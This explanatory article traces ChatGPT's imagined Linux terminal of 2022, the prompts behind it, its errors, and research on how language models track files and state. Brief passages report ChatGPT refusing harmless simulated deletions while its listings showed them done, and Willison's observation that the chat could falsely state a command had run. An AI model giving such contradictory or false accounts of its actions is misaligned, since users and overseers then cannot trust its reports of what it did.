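# Imagined computers: the ChatGPT virtual machine, WebSim, WorldSim and what they show about language models

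## The Linux terminal ChatGPT imagined in December 2022

An imagined computer is a terminal, website or operating system that exists only as text generated by a language model in response to a user. OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 (HISTORY.com Editors, *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released*, 2025). On 3 December, Jonas Degrave, a research scientist at the AI company DeepMind, created the best-known imagined computer by getting ChatGPT to answer typed commands as though it were a computer running the Linux operating system. He posted the session on his blog and credited the idea to Frederic Besse, who had told him about it that day.

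Others have since had models simulate websites (WebSim) and whole universes (WorldSim), and researchers now train models to imitate terminals and score the results. Degrave's session is still a good place to start because it is short and almost every step requires something different from the model.

### The session

A terminal is a window for typing commands. A program called the shell reads each command, has the operating system carry it out and prints any resulting text, though often there is none. Many commands act on the file system, the tree of folders (called directories in Linux) where a computer keeps its files. Degrave told ChatGPT to reply as a Linux terminal would, with the output and no explanations, and gave it a first command.

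That command was `pwd`, which prints the current directory, and ChatGPT answered with the root directory. He listed his home directory with `ls` and found it nearly empty. He then created a file containing the stock jokes that ChatGPT produced for everyone that week, and the jokes appeared when he displayed it.

Ars Technica's *No Linux?* (2022) reproduces a one-line Python program Degrave tried, which defines a function that multiplies a number by five and adds three, then applies it to 6. ChatGPT correctly printed 33. It also gave the right output for a program that lists the first ten prime numbers, and did so faster than Degrave's laptop. He then wrote a build file for Docker, a tool that packages a program together with the system it needs, and the packaged program printed its greeting. When he looked for a graphics processor, the machine had none.

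Degrave spent the rest of the session using the imagined machine's network connection. He pinged another computer to check that it was reachable, and replies came back. He looked up the current version of PyTorch, a machine-learning library, and got a plausible number. He then opened web pages in Lynx, a text-only browser. At OpenAI's own chat address, he found a page about a large language model named Assistant, ready to receive messages. He used a web-request command to ask Assistant a question about artificial intelligence, and it answered sensibly. Finally, he sent it his original instruction, and the chatbot on the imagined internet also started behaving like a Linux terminal.

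### A virtual machine that executes nothing

Degrave called ChatGPT's terminal a virtual machine. The case is interesting because the terminal differs from a virtual machine in the established sense.

A virtual machine is a computer made of software that runs on a real one. Since the 1970s, computer scientists have required virtual machines to meet three conditions. Programs inside the virtual machine must behave as they would on the original hardware, apart from differences in timing and available resources. They must run nearly as fast, so the real processor has to execute most of their instructions directly. The software that manages the virtual machine must also keep control of resources such as memory. An emulator, which executes another machine's instructions one by one in software, fails the speed condition.

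An emulator does at least execute the instructions. In the formal model that goes with the definition, a computer's state *S* at any moment consists of the contents of its memory, the mode of its processor, its place in the program, and the region of memory it may use. An instruction *i* is a function that turns one state into the next, *S′* = *i*(*S*). When a virtual machine runs Degrave's Python line, a long chain of these steps changes the memory, and the last few produce the 33 on the screen.

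OpenAI had built no such chain into ChatGPT, which could not run code at all in December 2022. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *ChatGPT Containers can now run bash, pip/npm install packages, and download files*, writes that this feature arrived nearly three years before January 2026, which puts it some months after Degrave's session. By the time Willison wrote, ChatGPT could run real shell commands in a container, a sealed-off environment on a real computer. A command whose output ChatGPT imagined in 2022 may therefore actually run today, and the text of the answer may not show the difference. Willison checks a separate activity log to see whether a command ran, because the main chat window could falsely state that it had.

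### Predicting the next piece of text

What ChatGPT did instead is easy to describe. A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, write the model as a conditional probability distribution:

*P*(*w*ₙ₊₁ | *w*₁ … *w*ₙ)

Here *w*₁ to *w*ₙ are the tokens so far, and the formula assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A neural network computes these probabilities, and its makers have trained it on a vast body of text to make its predictions as accurate as possible. To produce a reply, a program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the network again on the longer text, repeating these steps until the reply is complete.

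For the Python line, this means that the network had to predict "33" as a likely continuation of all the text before it. If anything multiplied six by five, the network did so while calculating which token was probable.

ChatGPT learned what terminals look like from its training text. Ars Technica lists the likely sources as software manuals, troubleshooting posts on internet forums and logged output from real shell sessions. The session logs are near-perfect examples of the task, since they consist of commands followed by what a real machine printed.

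The model continues a transcript that contains the instruction and every command and output so far. In *ChatGPT is now pretending to be a Linux machine*, one of the first reports in the trade press, Maddison explains that each new answer draws on the entire conversation. A joke from one reply can therefore reappear word for word several replies later.

A model can read only a limited amount of transcript at once, called its context window. Accounts of the window's size in early ChatGPT disagree. In a thread on OpenAI's user forum, *ChatGPT forgets everything after a few hours?*, a user recalls OpenAI's website giving a limit of up to 3,000 words. *Chatbots in a Honeypot World* (McKee and Noever, 2023), a study of imagined terminals as decoys for computer intruders, gives 8,000 tokens, or around 5,600 words, but reports no measurement behind the figure. Degrave's session of a dozen or so commands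 probably fitted within either limit.

Because the program draws each token at random from a distribution, the same instruction can produce different machines. McKee and Noever used almost exactly Degrave's wording, but their first `pwd` returned `/home/user` where his had returned the root directory. The wording may also have contributed, since their prompt differs from his by a few small words. OpenAI (2022) warned in its launch announcement that ChatGPT was sensitive to slight changes of phrasing and to repeated attempts at the same prompt. In either case, one early token can fix the machine's layout for the rest of the session.

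Shanahan and colleagues compare this to the game of twenty questions. A person playing it picks an object and sticks to it, but a chatbot told to think of an object only produces answers that fit its earlier ones, without settling on an object. If the player gives up, is told the object, and then regenerates that reply, the chatbot sometimes names a different object that fits all the answers just as well. Similarly, the folders of an imagined computer aren't settled until a command lists them. *Computers inside computers inside computers…* (2022), a blog post from the day after Degrave's discovery, noted the oddity of storing something "in a file system that did not exist until you asked".

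ChatGPT was also trained to do more than predict internet text. The first round of training produces a base model, which continues documents. Given the start of a terminal log, it would probably continue the log, including the user's next commands. OpenAI made ChatGPT by further training a model from its GPT-3.5 series. Human trainers wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant. Trainers then ranked alternative replies by quality, and OpenAI fitted a second model to those rankings and used its scores as the reward for further training. The resulting chat-tuned model treats a request as something to fulfil and stops after its own turn.

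Because of this tuning, Degrave needed only one paragraph of plain English to set up the machine. The tuning also made the imitation a little harder. OpenAI admitted that the new chatbot was often too wordy and tended to restate that it was a language model. A terminal does neither, so Degrave told it not to write explanations.

### Coherence and fidelity

An output from an imagined computer can be right in two senses. It has coherence if it agrees with what the same session has already shown, and fidelity if it matches what a real machine would have printed. Much confusion about Degrave's session comes from treating the two as the same.

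A small error shows the difference between coherence and fidelity. On 4 December, another early user set up a terminal in ChatGPT with his own prompt and stored the words "hi there" in a file. ChatGPT displayed the file correctly. He then ran `wc`, a command that counts lines, words and bytes, and ChatGPT reported one line, two words and ten bytes. Only the byte count was wrong. It should have been nine: seven letters, a space, and the invisible character that ends the line. No earlier output had included a length, so the error contradicted nothing on the screen. The session lost fidelity but stayed coherent in the sense used here.

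A single reply can lack fidelity to a real shell and also contradict earlier output. In McKee and Noever's session, the user started in `/home/user` and wrote a one-line Python program to a file. A real shell prints nothing in response to such a command, but ChatGPT printed `/home/user/Documents`. This also contradicted its earlier answer to `pwd`, since the user had not changed directories. ChatGPT still got the important parts right. The program ran and printed its greeting, then printed two greetings after the user added a second line. After the user deleted a folder, the next listing omitted it and included the new program file.

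A reader can check coherence from the transcript alone. To check fidelity, the reader needs a real computer or the ability to work out the answer, and must also decide which computer to compare the transcript with. Degrave's instruction didn't specify a machine. A Linux computer might print either the root directory or `/home/user` after `pwd`, so neither answer is a mistake. But the byte count should be nine on any ordinary Linux system.

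Researchers who want to measure fidelity therefore specify the machine first. In *Template Gap Reconstruction for Shell Output Simulation with Small Language Models* (2026), the instruction for one of the compared models lists the processor type, the Linux version, the amount of memory, the current directory and the files in it, with their owners and sizes. The terminal benchmark in *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) gives the model the visible screen and the user's keystrokes and requires the exact next state of the terminal. Degrave specified almost none of this, so many different outputs from ChatGPT could have been correct.

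He could also check only some of his results at a glance. Ten primes are easy to verify, but a user wouldn't notice anything wrong with a sparse home directory or a missing graphics processor unless the machine later contradicted itself. Users mostly see whether the output is coherent, and they can easily take that as evidence that the model is accurately simulating a real computer.

### The first reactions

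On Monday 5 December, Willison (2022), in *Building A Virtual Machine inside ChatGPT*, recommended the session as a remarkable creative use of the chatbot, with "surprisingly realistic results", and described the replies from the imagined OpenAI site as hallucinated. Ars Technica repeated the experiment the same day and found that it still worked. Its reporters installed imaginary software, connected to an imaginary text adventure and fought a troll there, and ChatGPT tracked the hit points correctly. They likened the chatbot to a text-based Holodeck, the room in *Star Trek* that can simulate any setting, but warned that it was less dependable as a source of facts. Hackaday's *A VM In An AI* (2022) praised the stunt, but told readers that this was the illusion of a Linux system and asked them not to fall for the hype.

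Ars Technica wrote that the virtual machine "can execute code", Maddison that ChatGPT had gone as far as executing Python, and Hackaday that it could run shell scripts. This wording was loose, because ChatGPT works by predicting likely words, as Ars Technica and Maddison also explained. It predicted the output people saw without running any code.

Some readers did not believe the session. On LessWrong, a forum about AI and reasoning, one of them asked whether anyone could confirm it from personal experience. This reader could see how a chatbot might fake a login screen, but thought the whole sequence was nearly impossible unless a real Linux machine was running in the background or the outputs had been heavily cherry-picked. The suspicion was fair, because a published session is a single sample and its author chooses what to publish.

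In the replies, the user with the ten-byte file posted his full log. ChatGPT had stored text and appeared to compile and run small C programs, but it had also made many errors, such as reporting early on that `/home` did not exist. Another user found that the basic steps worked but the internet connection did not. A third compared ChatGPT to a friend who pretends to be a computer without taking notes. The doubter was persuaded, and said that this mixture of startling successes and odd failures was much closer to what one would expect of a language model. Some of the wrong outputs were consistent with each other but not with the files they were supposed to come from.

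The effect was real, though less clean than Degrave's selection suggested. It was less clear how to interpret it. Degrave wrote that ChatGPT seemed to understand how file systems work. *Computers inside computers inside computers…* expressed astonishment but also criticized the casual anthropomorphism of such language. The model could reproduce a file of jokes by copying from the transcript, which takes no understanding of files. Copying would not be enough to produce the number 33, which the model had to get from somewhere other than the command it was answering. These cases raise the questions of what a model must represent to simulate a computer that does not exist, and what its mistakes, even one extra byte, show about how it does so.

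## How a written instruction turns a chatbot into a shell

Degrave set up his virtual machine with 82 words of ordinary English. They include no sample outputs, and the only detail they give about the computer is that it runs Linux. Most of them limit what ChatGPT may put in a reply, because OpenAI had trained it to hold a conversation, which a terminal doesn't do.

### The instruction, clause by clause

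Degrave began the instruction by giving ChatGPT a role: "I want you to act as a Linux terminal." Without this sentence, a chatbot that receives only `pwd` would probably explain what the command does. He then specified that he would type commands and ChatGPT would reply with "what the terminal should show".

That phrase is slightly ambiguous, because a real terminal window shows not only output but also the command just typed and the shell's prompt, a short marker such as `$` that signals the shell is ready for a command. In his next sentence, Degrave asks for the output only, but models didn't always follow this instruction. LangChain's *ChatGPT Clone*, a worked example in the documentation of a programming library, replays his session on another OpenAI model. In most replies, that model printed a dollar sign and a copy of the command above the output.

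The output had to come "inside one unique code block, and nothing else". A code block is a box of fixed-width text in the chat window, which keeps columns aligned. The words "nothing else" excluded greetings and advice. Another user set no such rule when asking ChatGPT for a bulletin board system from 1987, a computer people dialled into by modem to read messages and play games. ChatGPT drew a menu, then explained in several sentences what each option would do.

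"Do not write explanations" repeats the point, probably usefully. In January 2023, a user had ChatGPT imitate a Jupyter notebook, a document in which programmers run pieces of Python and see each result underneath. This user hadn't asked for brevity, and ChatGPT introduced one result with "the output would be", describing the notebook instead of imitating it.

The ban on typing commands addresses a different problem, which is that a model that has learned from session logs can write the user's commands as well as the computer's output. In LangChain's replay, the user typed `cd ~`, which moves to the home directory and prints nothing on a real machine. Although the prompt included the ban, the model added a `pwd` that the user had not typed and answered it with `/home/user`.

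Degrave reserved curly brackets for plain English, which let the user direct the game from outside the imaginary machine. A real shell would try to run the same words as a command. In LangChain's replay, the user asked in brackets for a file with some jokes in it, and the model wrote the commands to create and fill it. The bulletin board user had no such convention, so when a text file supposedly from 1987 covered the 2010s, the user had to address ChatGPT by name to complain. ChatGPT apologized to "jbrown", the user's account name on the imaginary system.

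ChatGPT also sometimes used the brackets in its own output. McKee and Noever reused Degrave's wording for a Mac terminal and typed `whoami`, which prints the current user's name. ChatGPT printed "{Your user name}". Later it put whole explanations inside brackets, including a warning about a command that crashes a computer by endlessly copying itself. When the user objected, ChatGPT apologized, promised to give the output without comments, and printed another bracketed warning.

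The last sentence of the instruction gives the first command, `pwd`. Without a command to answer, a chat-tuned model would probably have replied in prose that it agreed to act as a shell, and that reply would have become the first entry in the transcript.

These clauses only make some replies more likely than others, so ChatGPT could slip out of the role. In McKee and Noever's imitation of DOS, Microsoft's older command line, the user typed `exit`. A real window would have closed, so ChatGPT had no obvious text to print. It replied that it was an artificial intelligence and couldn't end the session. Told to delete every file in a folder, it declined and warned about data loss, but its next listing showed the folder empty. It then declined to rename a batch file, but the next listing showed the file under its new name, even though the earlier deletion should have removed it. The refusals read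 like a cautious chatbot's replies and didn't match the listings, which read like a terminal log.

Other users added clauses to head off such objections. In a version published on the code-sharing site GitHub, the user pandaninjas asked ChatGPT to "pretend as if there is a filesystem" and to emulate network requests, while conceding that it could do neither for real.

### Where the shell's behaviour comes from

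Degrave's 82-word instruction doesn't explain what `pwd` does, so ChatGPT must have learned that already. In *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, Reynolds and McDonell (2021) showed that GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, can do significantly better with a prompt that has no examples than with one that has several. They suggested that examples, in such cases, mostly help the model locate a task it has already learned. On that view, Degrave's instruction works by pointing ChatGPT to terminal behaviour it learned from its training text.

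ChatGPT would have learned different things from the manuals, forum posts and session logs that Ars Technica named as likely sources. Pasted sessions contain many fixed phrases. When McKee and Noever installed a remote-access program on an imagined Linux machine, ChatGPT began with "Reading package lists... Done", as the real installer does. Another early user wondered why ChatGPT had printed `^C`, the mark that appears when someone presses Control-C to stop a program, even though nobody had pressed it. A likely explanation is that people who paste the output of a command that runs until interrupted, such as `ping` on Linux, usually paste that mark too.

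ChatGPT had learned the form of help pages from manuals, but it could get the content wrong. When asked for help with `reg`, the command that edits the Windows settings database, it printed a list of single-letter switches. The real page lists operations such as `QUERY` and `ADD`. But the examples at the bottom of ChatGPT's page used those operations correctly. This is roughly what one would expect from a model trained on what people post, since they post working `reg` commands far more often than the help page.

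Tutorials and pasted logs also left traces in ChatGPT's machines, which were full of placeholders. The user was called `user`, one computer was called `hostname`, and a disk had the serial number `XXXX-XXXX`. Tutorial writers use placeholders because they write for any reader's machine, and people use them to hide private details before they paste a log.

This also helps explain why the first replies were so generic. McKee and Noever got the same eight folders in the home directory as LangChain: Desktop, Documents, Downloads, Music, Pictures, Public, Templates and Videos. Many desktop versions of Linux create these folders for each new user. Real home directories also contain personal files, but their names differ from person to person, so any one name has a low probability. The default folders appear in many logs. With no information about the owner, a model's best prediction is the default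 folders, even though few computers in daily use have only those.

### How the first answers fix the machine

LangChain's page shows two different starting directories. The first printed answer is `/home/user`, the same as McKee and Noever's, but the history sent with the next command gives the root directory, the same as Degrave's. The page probably combines two runs.

The LessWrong user whose machine miscounted a file's bytes had a worse start. He asked ChatGPT to pretend to be a terminal window and add no commentary. It placed him in `/home/user`, but `ls` printed the top-level folders of a Linux system, including `home`. When he tried to enter `/home`, ChatGPT repeated the listing and then reported that no such directory existed.

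These openings matter because the model's input includes its own earlier output as well as the user's words, so an invented folder affects later predictions in the same way as a fact the user supplied. On the LessWrong user's machine, the early listing kept reappearing. Much later, when `/home` had come into existence, ChatGPT listed the same top-level folders inside it.

His session improved after he typed `sudo bash`, which opens a shell with administrator rights. ChatGPT printed a new prompt beginning `root@hostname`, and most of its later replies kept that layout and showed the commands working. Earlier failed commands in the transcript may have made further failures likely, until the new prompt made it look like the work of a competent administrator, whose commands would probably succeed. A single session isn't enough to confirm this, because he also moved on to different commands.

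Earlier output can even outweigh a new instruction. Partway through their Linux session, McKee and Noever told ChatGPT to keep the same rules but act as a DOS command line, and typed `dir`, the DOS command for listing files. ChatGPT printed its original Linux listing again, including a folder they had deleted. When they asked for DOS at the start of a new conversation, `dir` produced a proper DOS header with a drive name and serial number.

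LangChain's replay is the clearest case, because its program sent the model only the last two exchanges with each new command. By the fourth input, the instruction to act as a terminal had dropped out. Apart from the new command, the prompt contained only the last two commands with their outputs and a stock introduction describing a general-purpose assistant. The model still responded as a terminal. It printed 33 for Degrave's Python line, listed the first ten primes and simulated running the Docker file. It also reported a graphics card, which Degrave's machine had lacked. The recent exchanges were enough to show the model what kind of text to continue, much as Reynolds and McDonell would predict.

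### Earlier attempts and later variants

People had experimented with similar ideas on GPT-3. When OpenAI opened access to the model in 2020, its website advertised a "Natural Language Shell" that worked in the opposite direction, with the user writing English and GPT-3 writing the command. AI Dungeon, a text adventure, used the model to invent a world in response to what the player typed.

*Imaginary Programming with Emacs* (Mulligan, 2021) came closer to Degrave's idea. This talk, for users of the programmable text editor Emacs, presented functions such as `ieval`, an imaginary version of the standard function that runs code. A language model supplied the result, although Mulligan noted that people behind the scenes could do so instead. In *Imaginary Programming*, the conference's description of the talk, Mulligan called this a way to create software without conventional code, needing only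 one or more language models. His project came to include an interpreter for any programming language a user could imagine and a browser for an imaginary web. It required special software, whereas anyone with a ChatGPT account could paste in Degrave's paragraph.

That made variants easy to produce. Maddison described a different bulletin board, where ChatGPT imitated the modem dialling in and then put an invented user called Lisa in a chatroom. The Jupyter user of January 2023 started with a greeting and some arithmetic, moved on to translation software, and had the imaginary notebook train small neural networks.

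McKee and Noever tried the widest range of machines. They wrote ten prompts, mostly by changing the name of the machine and the first command: four for DOS, three for Linux, and one each for a Mac, a Jupyter notebook and PowerShell, a newer Windows shell. The rules about output and explanations hardly changed, so that part of Degrave's wording is not specific to Linux. Their study is a set of demonstrations, without scores or comparisons to real machines. Some of the imitations were superficial. The Mac's first listing had a Linux-style `home` folder but no `Users` or `Applications`. The notebook timed a two-second pause over four runs and reported no variation, although real timings almost always vary.

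*Act as a virtual machine*, an online page of prompts, has two versions that change the task. One has an excited football commentator describe the user's commands after each output. The other adds that the computer already holds the code for a Twitter clone, which the user then explores with ordinary commands. Degrave had left the model to invent what is on the disk, but the Twitter version specifies it.

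### A simulator's prompt in 2026

In the LessWrong thread of December 2022, one reader guessed that ChatGPT had learned mostly from help articles and tutorials, and asked what a model trained on an actual terminal would be like. The Qwen Team (2026) has since trained such models in *Qwen-AgentWorld*. These language world models predict how an environment responds to an action. Their training data included public recordings of terminal sessions and logs from real machines the team ran for this purpose. In each example, the model was given the session up to some command and had to predict the terminal's actual output.

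The team's terminal prompt has five parts. A task description requires the exact next state of the terminal and gives rules for errors, side effects and formatting. The next part defines the possible actions, including Control-C and waiting. Degrave's game had neither action, so a user could not watch a download progress or interrupt it.

The third part is the initial state. In the published example, the machine runs Ubuntu 22.04.3, a version of Linux, with Python 3.10.12, 16 gigabytes of memory and 41 gigabytes of free disk space, and the session starts in `/workspace`. Given these details, the only correct reply to `pwd` is `/workspace`, and the only correct Python version is 3.10.12. Other details stay open, such as times and the numbers a system assigns to running programs. The automated judge that scored answers during training had instructions meant to keep it from penalizing a model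 for differences in these open details.

The fourth part is a set of demonstrations. One shows the command to download a code project, then a three-second wait, then the progress messages. Each sample output includes the shell's prompt and the typed command, if there is one, which settles the question that Degrave's wording left open.

The optional fifth part sets up a scenario. In the example, the machine has only 2 gigabytes of free disk space, so PyTorch downloads normally but then fails to install. This contradicts the 41 gigabytes in the initial state, and the model has to follow the scenario instead. Researchers can use such scenarios to give AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a computer, practice with failures that rarely occur on real machines.

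The team wrote these prompts partly with a program, which drafted the general wording, tested it on real sessions and revised it over ten rounds. Twelve runs produced templates of about 30 to 1,100 lines, which people then reviewed. One stage of training picked at random from ten of these templates so that the model would learn to handle different phrasings.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* summarizes the task as a function that takes the prompt *c*, all earlier outputs *o* and all actions *a*, and returns a predicted next output:

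*ô*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*c*, *o*₁ … *o*ₜ, *a*₁ … *a*ₜ)

Degrave's game fits the same formula, with his 82-word instruction as *c*. A longer *c* can specify the machine's starting state in great detail, but it can't record what the user does next. If the user creates a file, the model has to infer from the earlier actions and outputs that the file exists and what is in it.

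## Where the imagined files are kept

An imagined computer has no disk, so saving a file on it changes nothing outside the conversation. The file lasts from one command to the next only if the model can find its contents in the transcript or work them out from it.

If a model settled on a file's contents without printing them, no trace of that choice would remain for the next command. *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (Kocakir and Ugurdag, 2026) examines the places outside the text where such a choice might be stored. The network's weights, the numbers set by training, are the same for every user and don't change during a conversation. The server also holds intermediate results in memory while it generates text, but these follow entirely from the weights and the text, because chance enters only when the program draws a token and adds it to the text. Some newer models write private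 working before they answer, and some services keep it for later turns, but ChatGPT had no such private working in December 2022.

Files are easiest to keep when the user has typed their contents or an earlier command has printed them, because the model only has to copy the text. But many commands change files without printing anything: `rm` deletes a file, `mv` moves it and `>` overwrites it. The old contents stay in the transcript, and the model has to combine them with the later command to work out the file's current state. When a user opens a file whose contents nobody has typed or seen, the model has to make them up.

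### One user's saved files

The LessWrong user whose machine counted nine bytes as ten tested ChatGPT's storage much harder than Degrave did. He saved "hi there" in a file called `x` and "5+7" in a file called `y`, and ChatGPT displayed each correctly. When he asked for both with one command, it printed the pair three times, probably because he had asked for `x` three times in a row a few commands earlier.

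He then tested changes that were never displayed. He wrote a one-line C program that printed "ho ho" and saved it as `z.c`. He used a command to save a new version with every "h" replaced by "g", then compiled it without displaying the altered text. The program printed "go go", as it should. He put a compiled copy of this version at `flub/z`, overwrote `z.c` with a version that used a capital H, and compiled that one to `glik/z`. The two programs correctly printed "go go" and "Ho Ho". Later he moved everything in `flub` to `xbb`. ChatGPT then reported that `flub/z` did not exist, and `xbb/z` printed "go go".

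ChatGPT made its worst mistake just before that move. He used `dd`, a copying tool, to take the first 15 characters of `z.c`, and then added an ending of his own. Those characters are `main(){printf("`, so the new program should have printed "veeeeely". It printed "go veeeeely". ChatGPT had copied three characters too many, but that alone would have given "Ho veeeeely", because `z.c` now contained "Ho Ho". The "go" came from the version he had overwritten. When he displayed the new source file, it also contained "go veeeeely", so it matched the program's output but not the file he had copied from.

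ChatGPT left some files out of its listings. When he listed the folder after creating three new directories, it gave eight names but omitted `x` and `y`, the first two files he had saved there. A later listing gave the same eight names, although he had made four more files since. ChatGPT may have copied its earlier listing instead of collecting the names again.

Those four files, `a`, `b`, `c` and `d`, contained the letters A, X, T and H. He displayed them in various orders, sometimes sending the result through `sort`, which puts lines in alphabetical order.

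| Files displayed | Sorted? | Correct output | ChatGPT's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| a b c d | yes | A H T X | A H T X |
| a a c b d d | no | A A T X H H | AA CT B HD HD |
| a a c b d d | yes | A A H H T X | AA B CT HD HD |
| a b c d | yes | A H T X | A H T X |
| a b b c c d | yes | A H T T X X | A B B C C D |

In the last row, ChatGPT printed the file names in capitals instead of the files' contents. The second and third rows mix names with contents. The third is a correctly sorted copy of the second, so it is consistent with the output just before it, but both rows contradict the commands that created the files. The first row is better evidence of a successful lookup than the fourth, because ChatGPT could have copied the fourth from the first.

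### How a model finds the right contents

Outside researchers can't look inside the 2022 version of ChatGPT, so the best explanations come from experiments on models with public weights. Like ChatGPT, these models are transformers. A transformer represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, and revises the list in a series of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention brings in information from the activations of other tokens. This lets the model use a file saved near the beginning of a transcript when it responds to a command at the end.

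To answer `cat b`, a model has to find the contents that belong to `b` and not those of `a` or `c`. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied the same problem with people and countries. Their text placed Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and then asked for Bob's city. They proposed that the model gives both members of a pair a matching marker, which they call a binding ID. For a country *a* in pair number *k*, the activations are roughly a sum:

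Γ(*a*, *k*) = *f*(*a*) + *b*(*k*)

The first term represents the country and the second is the marker. The person's name has a marker for the same *k*, and the model answers by finding the country whose marker matches.

If this is right, swapping the markers should swap the answers. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the two markers, then added it to one country's activations and subtracted it from the other's. Accuracy fell from 99% to 0% on questions about the first person and from 100% to 3% on questions about the second. When they also swapped the markers on the people, so that the pairs matched again, accuracy rose to 97% and 99%. Adding random numbers instead had almost no effect.

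ChatGPT needed a link of this kind to get from `b` to X, and the first row of the table suggests it had one. The experiment doesn't show why the lookup failed when the user repeated file names. The wrong outputs contain the letters he had just typed, so the names in the command may have influenced the output more than the contents saved earlier.

Position in the sequence might also matter. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025), which covers nine models and ten tasks, reports that models can reliably find an item by its place in the sequence when it comes near the beginning or end. In the middle, this signal becomes diffuse and the models depend on two other mechanisms. That would fit the second row, where only `b` has lost its contents completely. It fits the last row less well, because `d`, the last file he had created, also came out wrong.

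### How a model works out what has changed

The model only needs to look up a file's contents if they haven't changed. When a command changes the file without printing the result, the model also has to combine the original contents with that command. Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, looked for signs of this in two older models, BART and T5. In one of their tasks, a text describes several beakers of coloured liquid and then gives instructions to pour, drain or mix them, without stating the results.

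The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a fact from a model's activations, here what each beaker now holds. With T5, the probe correctly predicted the contents of 75.5% of beakers, compared with 62.7% from assuming that nothing had changed. It got every beaker right in only 14.3% of scenes. In a second task, based on text-adventure games, it recovered 96.9% of the facts when scored by object or pair of objects, and 53.8% of complete scenes.

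A probe can detect information that the model never uses, so the researchers also changed the activations. They took a text in which the first beaker had been emptied and replaced the activations for the second beaker with ones from a text in which that beaker was empty. Neither text left both beakers empty, but 75.4% of the instructions T5 generated next made sense with two empty beakers, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% for the original texts. The model was using something like a record of the beakers' current contents.

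BART and T5 read a whole passage before they write anything, so the activations for a beaker's first description can reflect what happens to it later. Models like ChatGPT read from left to right, so when the LessWrong user overwrote `z.c`, the activations for his earlier commands could not change. The model had to store the new state in the activations for later text or work it out when he asked.

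Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, tested these possibilities with a task that Kim and Schuster introduced in 2023. The model reads a text that lists the contents of seven boxes and describes up to twelve operations that put objects in, take them out or move them. It then has to state what one box contains. If no operation affects that box, the model can copy the answer from the first sentence. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) therefore separates these cases from the ones that require tracking.

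Tang and colleagues probed the activations of CodeLlama-13B, a model with 13 billion weights trained partly on code, just before it named the first object. One set of probes predicted which box each object was in. For objects the text had mentioned, these probes were right less than 30% of the time, compared with about 12% for guessing. Another set predicted only whether an object was in the box being asked about, and these were right nearly 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The model seemed to gather what it needed for one box once the question made clear which box that was, rather than update a list of all the boxes as it read.

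Such a method would have a lot to sort through in the transcript of `z.c`. By the time of the `dd` command, the user had written to the file four times, twice with the "go go" version, and ChatGPT had printed "go go" twice. A model that collects everything relevant at once also has to work out which version came last. Confusion between versions is a plausible source of the stray "go", though the boxes task involves adding and removing objects, not rewriting text.

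Deletion worked strangely in the models Tang and colleagues studied. When the text said to remove an object from a box, the model attached a kind of "removed" tag to the object itself, with little regard for the box. This is harmless in Kim and Schuster's task, where each object appears in only one place. The researchers predicted that it would cause errors elsewhere and wrote 300 examples of each of three new situations:

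| Situation | CodeLlama-13B leaves out the object | Llama-3.1-70B leaves out the object |
|---|---|---|
| The text removes a hat from a box that has no hat, then asks about the box that has one | 84% | 49% |
| Two boxes each hold a pill, and the text removes only one | 56% | 27% |
| The text removes a peach from one box and puts it in another | 62% | 1% |

Erasing the tag from the smaller model's activations brought back the missing object in 66% of the failures in the first situation and 73% in the second, but only 24% in the third, where the model also had to put two operations in the right order.

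Files often share a name, so the second situation is common on a computer. A user might delete `notes.txt` from one folder and keep a file with the same name in another. The LessWrong user came close to testing this. After he moved a program called `z` out of `flub`, the `z` in `glik` still printed "Ho Ho". But his `mv` command used a wildcard and never mentioned `z`, and `glik/z` had printed "Ho Ho" before, so ChatGPT could have copied the earlier output.

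Transformers can learn a more systematic method when researchers train them for it. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained models to report the order of three or five objects after a long series of rearrangements. The models didn't simulate the rearrangements one at a time. They combined neighbouring ones in groups, using the fact that

*a*₀*a*₁*a*₂*a*₃ = (*a*₀*a*₁)(*a*₂*a*₃)

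Each layer can double the length of the groups, so eight rearrangements need three rounds of combining instead of seven. Some models also used a shortcut, first working out whether the series amounted to an odd or even number of swaps, which rules out half the possible orders. These models usually did worse on longer series. Accuracy was near perfect up to about 100 rearrangements, the length of the training examples, and then dropped steeply. The paper leaves open whether models use either method on ordinary text. Tang and colleagues found no such layer-by-layer updating. They suspect this is because their texts name each object, so a model can simply retrieve it.

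How well a model keeps track of things also depends on the form of the text. Earlier work on the boxes task suggested that a model needed at least 7 billion weights and a lot of training on code. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) reports that models with under a billion weights do far better when they follow people and things through a natural story. A shell session, with its short names and terse commands, is closer to the boxes task than to a story.

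### Files nobody has opened

The LessWrong user's machine also had files whose contents never appeared. He searched `/etc/passwd`, the list of user accounts, for the word "root" and got one line. He then had ChatGPT count the file's lines, and it reported 170, though the other 169 never appeared in the transcript. ChatGPT avoided inventing contents for two standard system files by answering "Permission denied" when he tried to open them, although he was working as administrator and a real machine would have shown them.

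If he had displayed the whole account list, ChatGPT would have had to invent most of it at that moment. Regenerating the reply might then have produced different accounts, just as the chatbot in Shanahan and colleagues' game of twenty questions can reveal a different object.

What ChatGPT has already printed does narrow the choice. Kocakir and Ugurdag make this exact with a number game called Bulls and Cows. The host picks a secret five-digit number with no repeated digits, and there are 27,216 of these. After each guess, the host reports how many digits are in the right place and how many belong elsewhere. The secrets still possible after *t* guesses are

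*C*ₜ = {*s* : *f*(*s*, *g*ᵢ) = *r*ᵢ for every *i* ≤ *t*}

where *s* is a possible secret, *g*ᵢ a guess, *r*ᵢ the host's answer and *f* the scoring rule. For an unseen file, *s* would be its possible contents, and the guesses and answers would be commands and outputs. After the line count, only versions of the account list with 170 lines remain.

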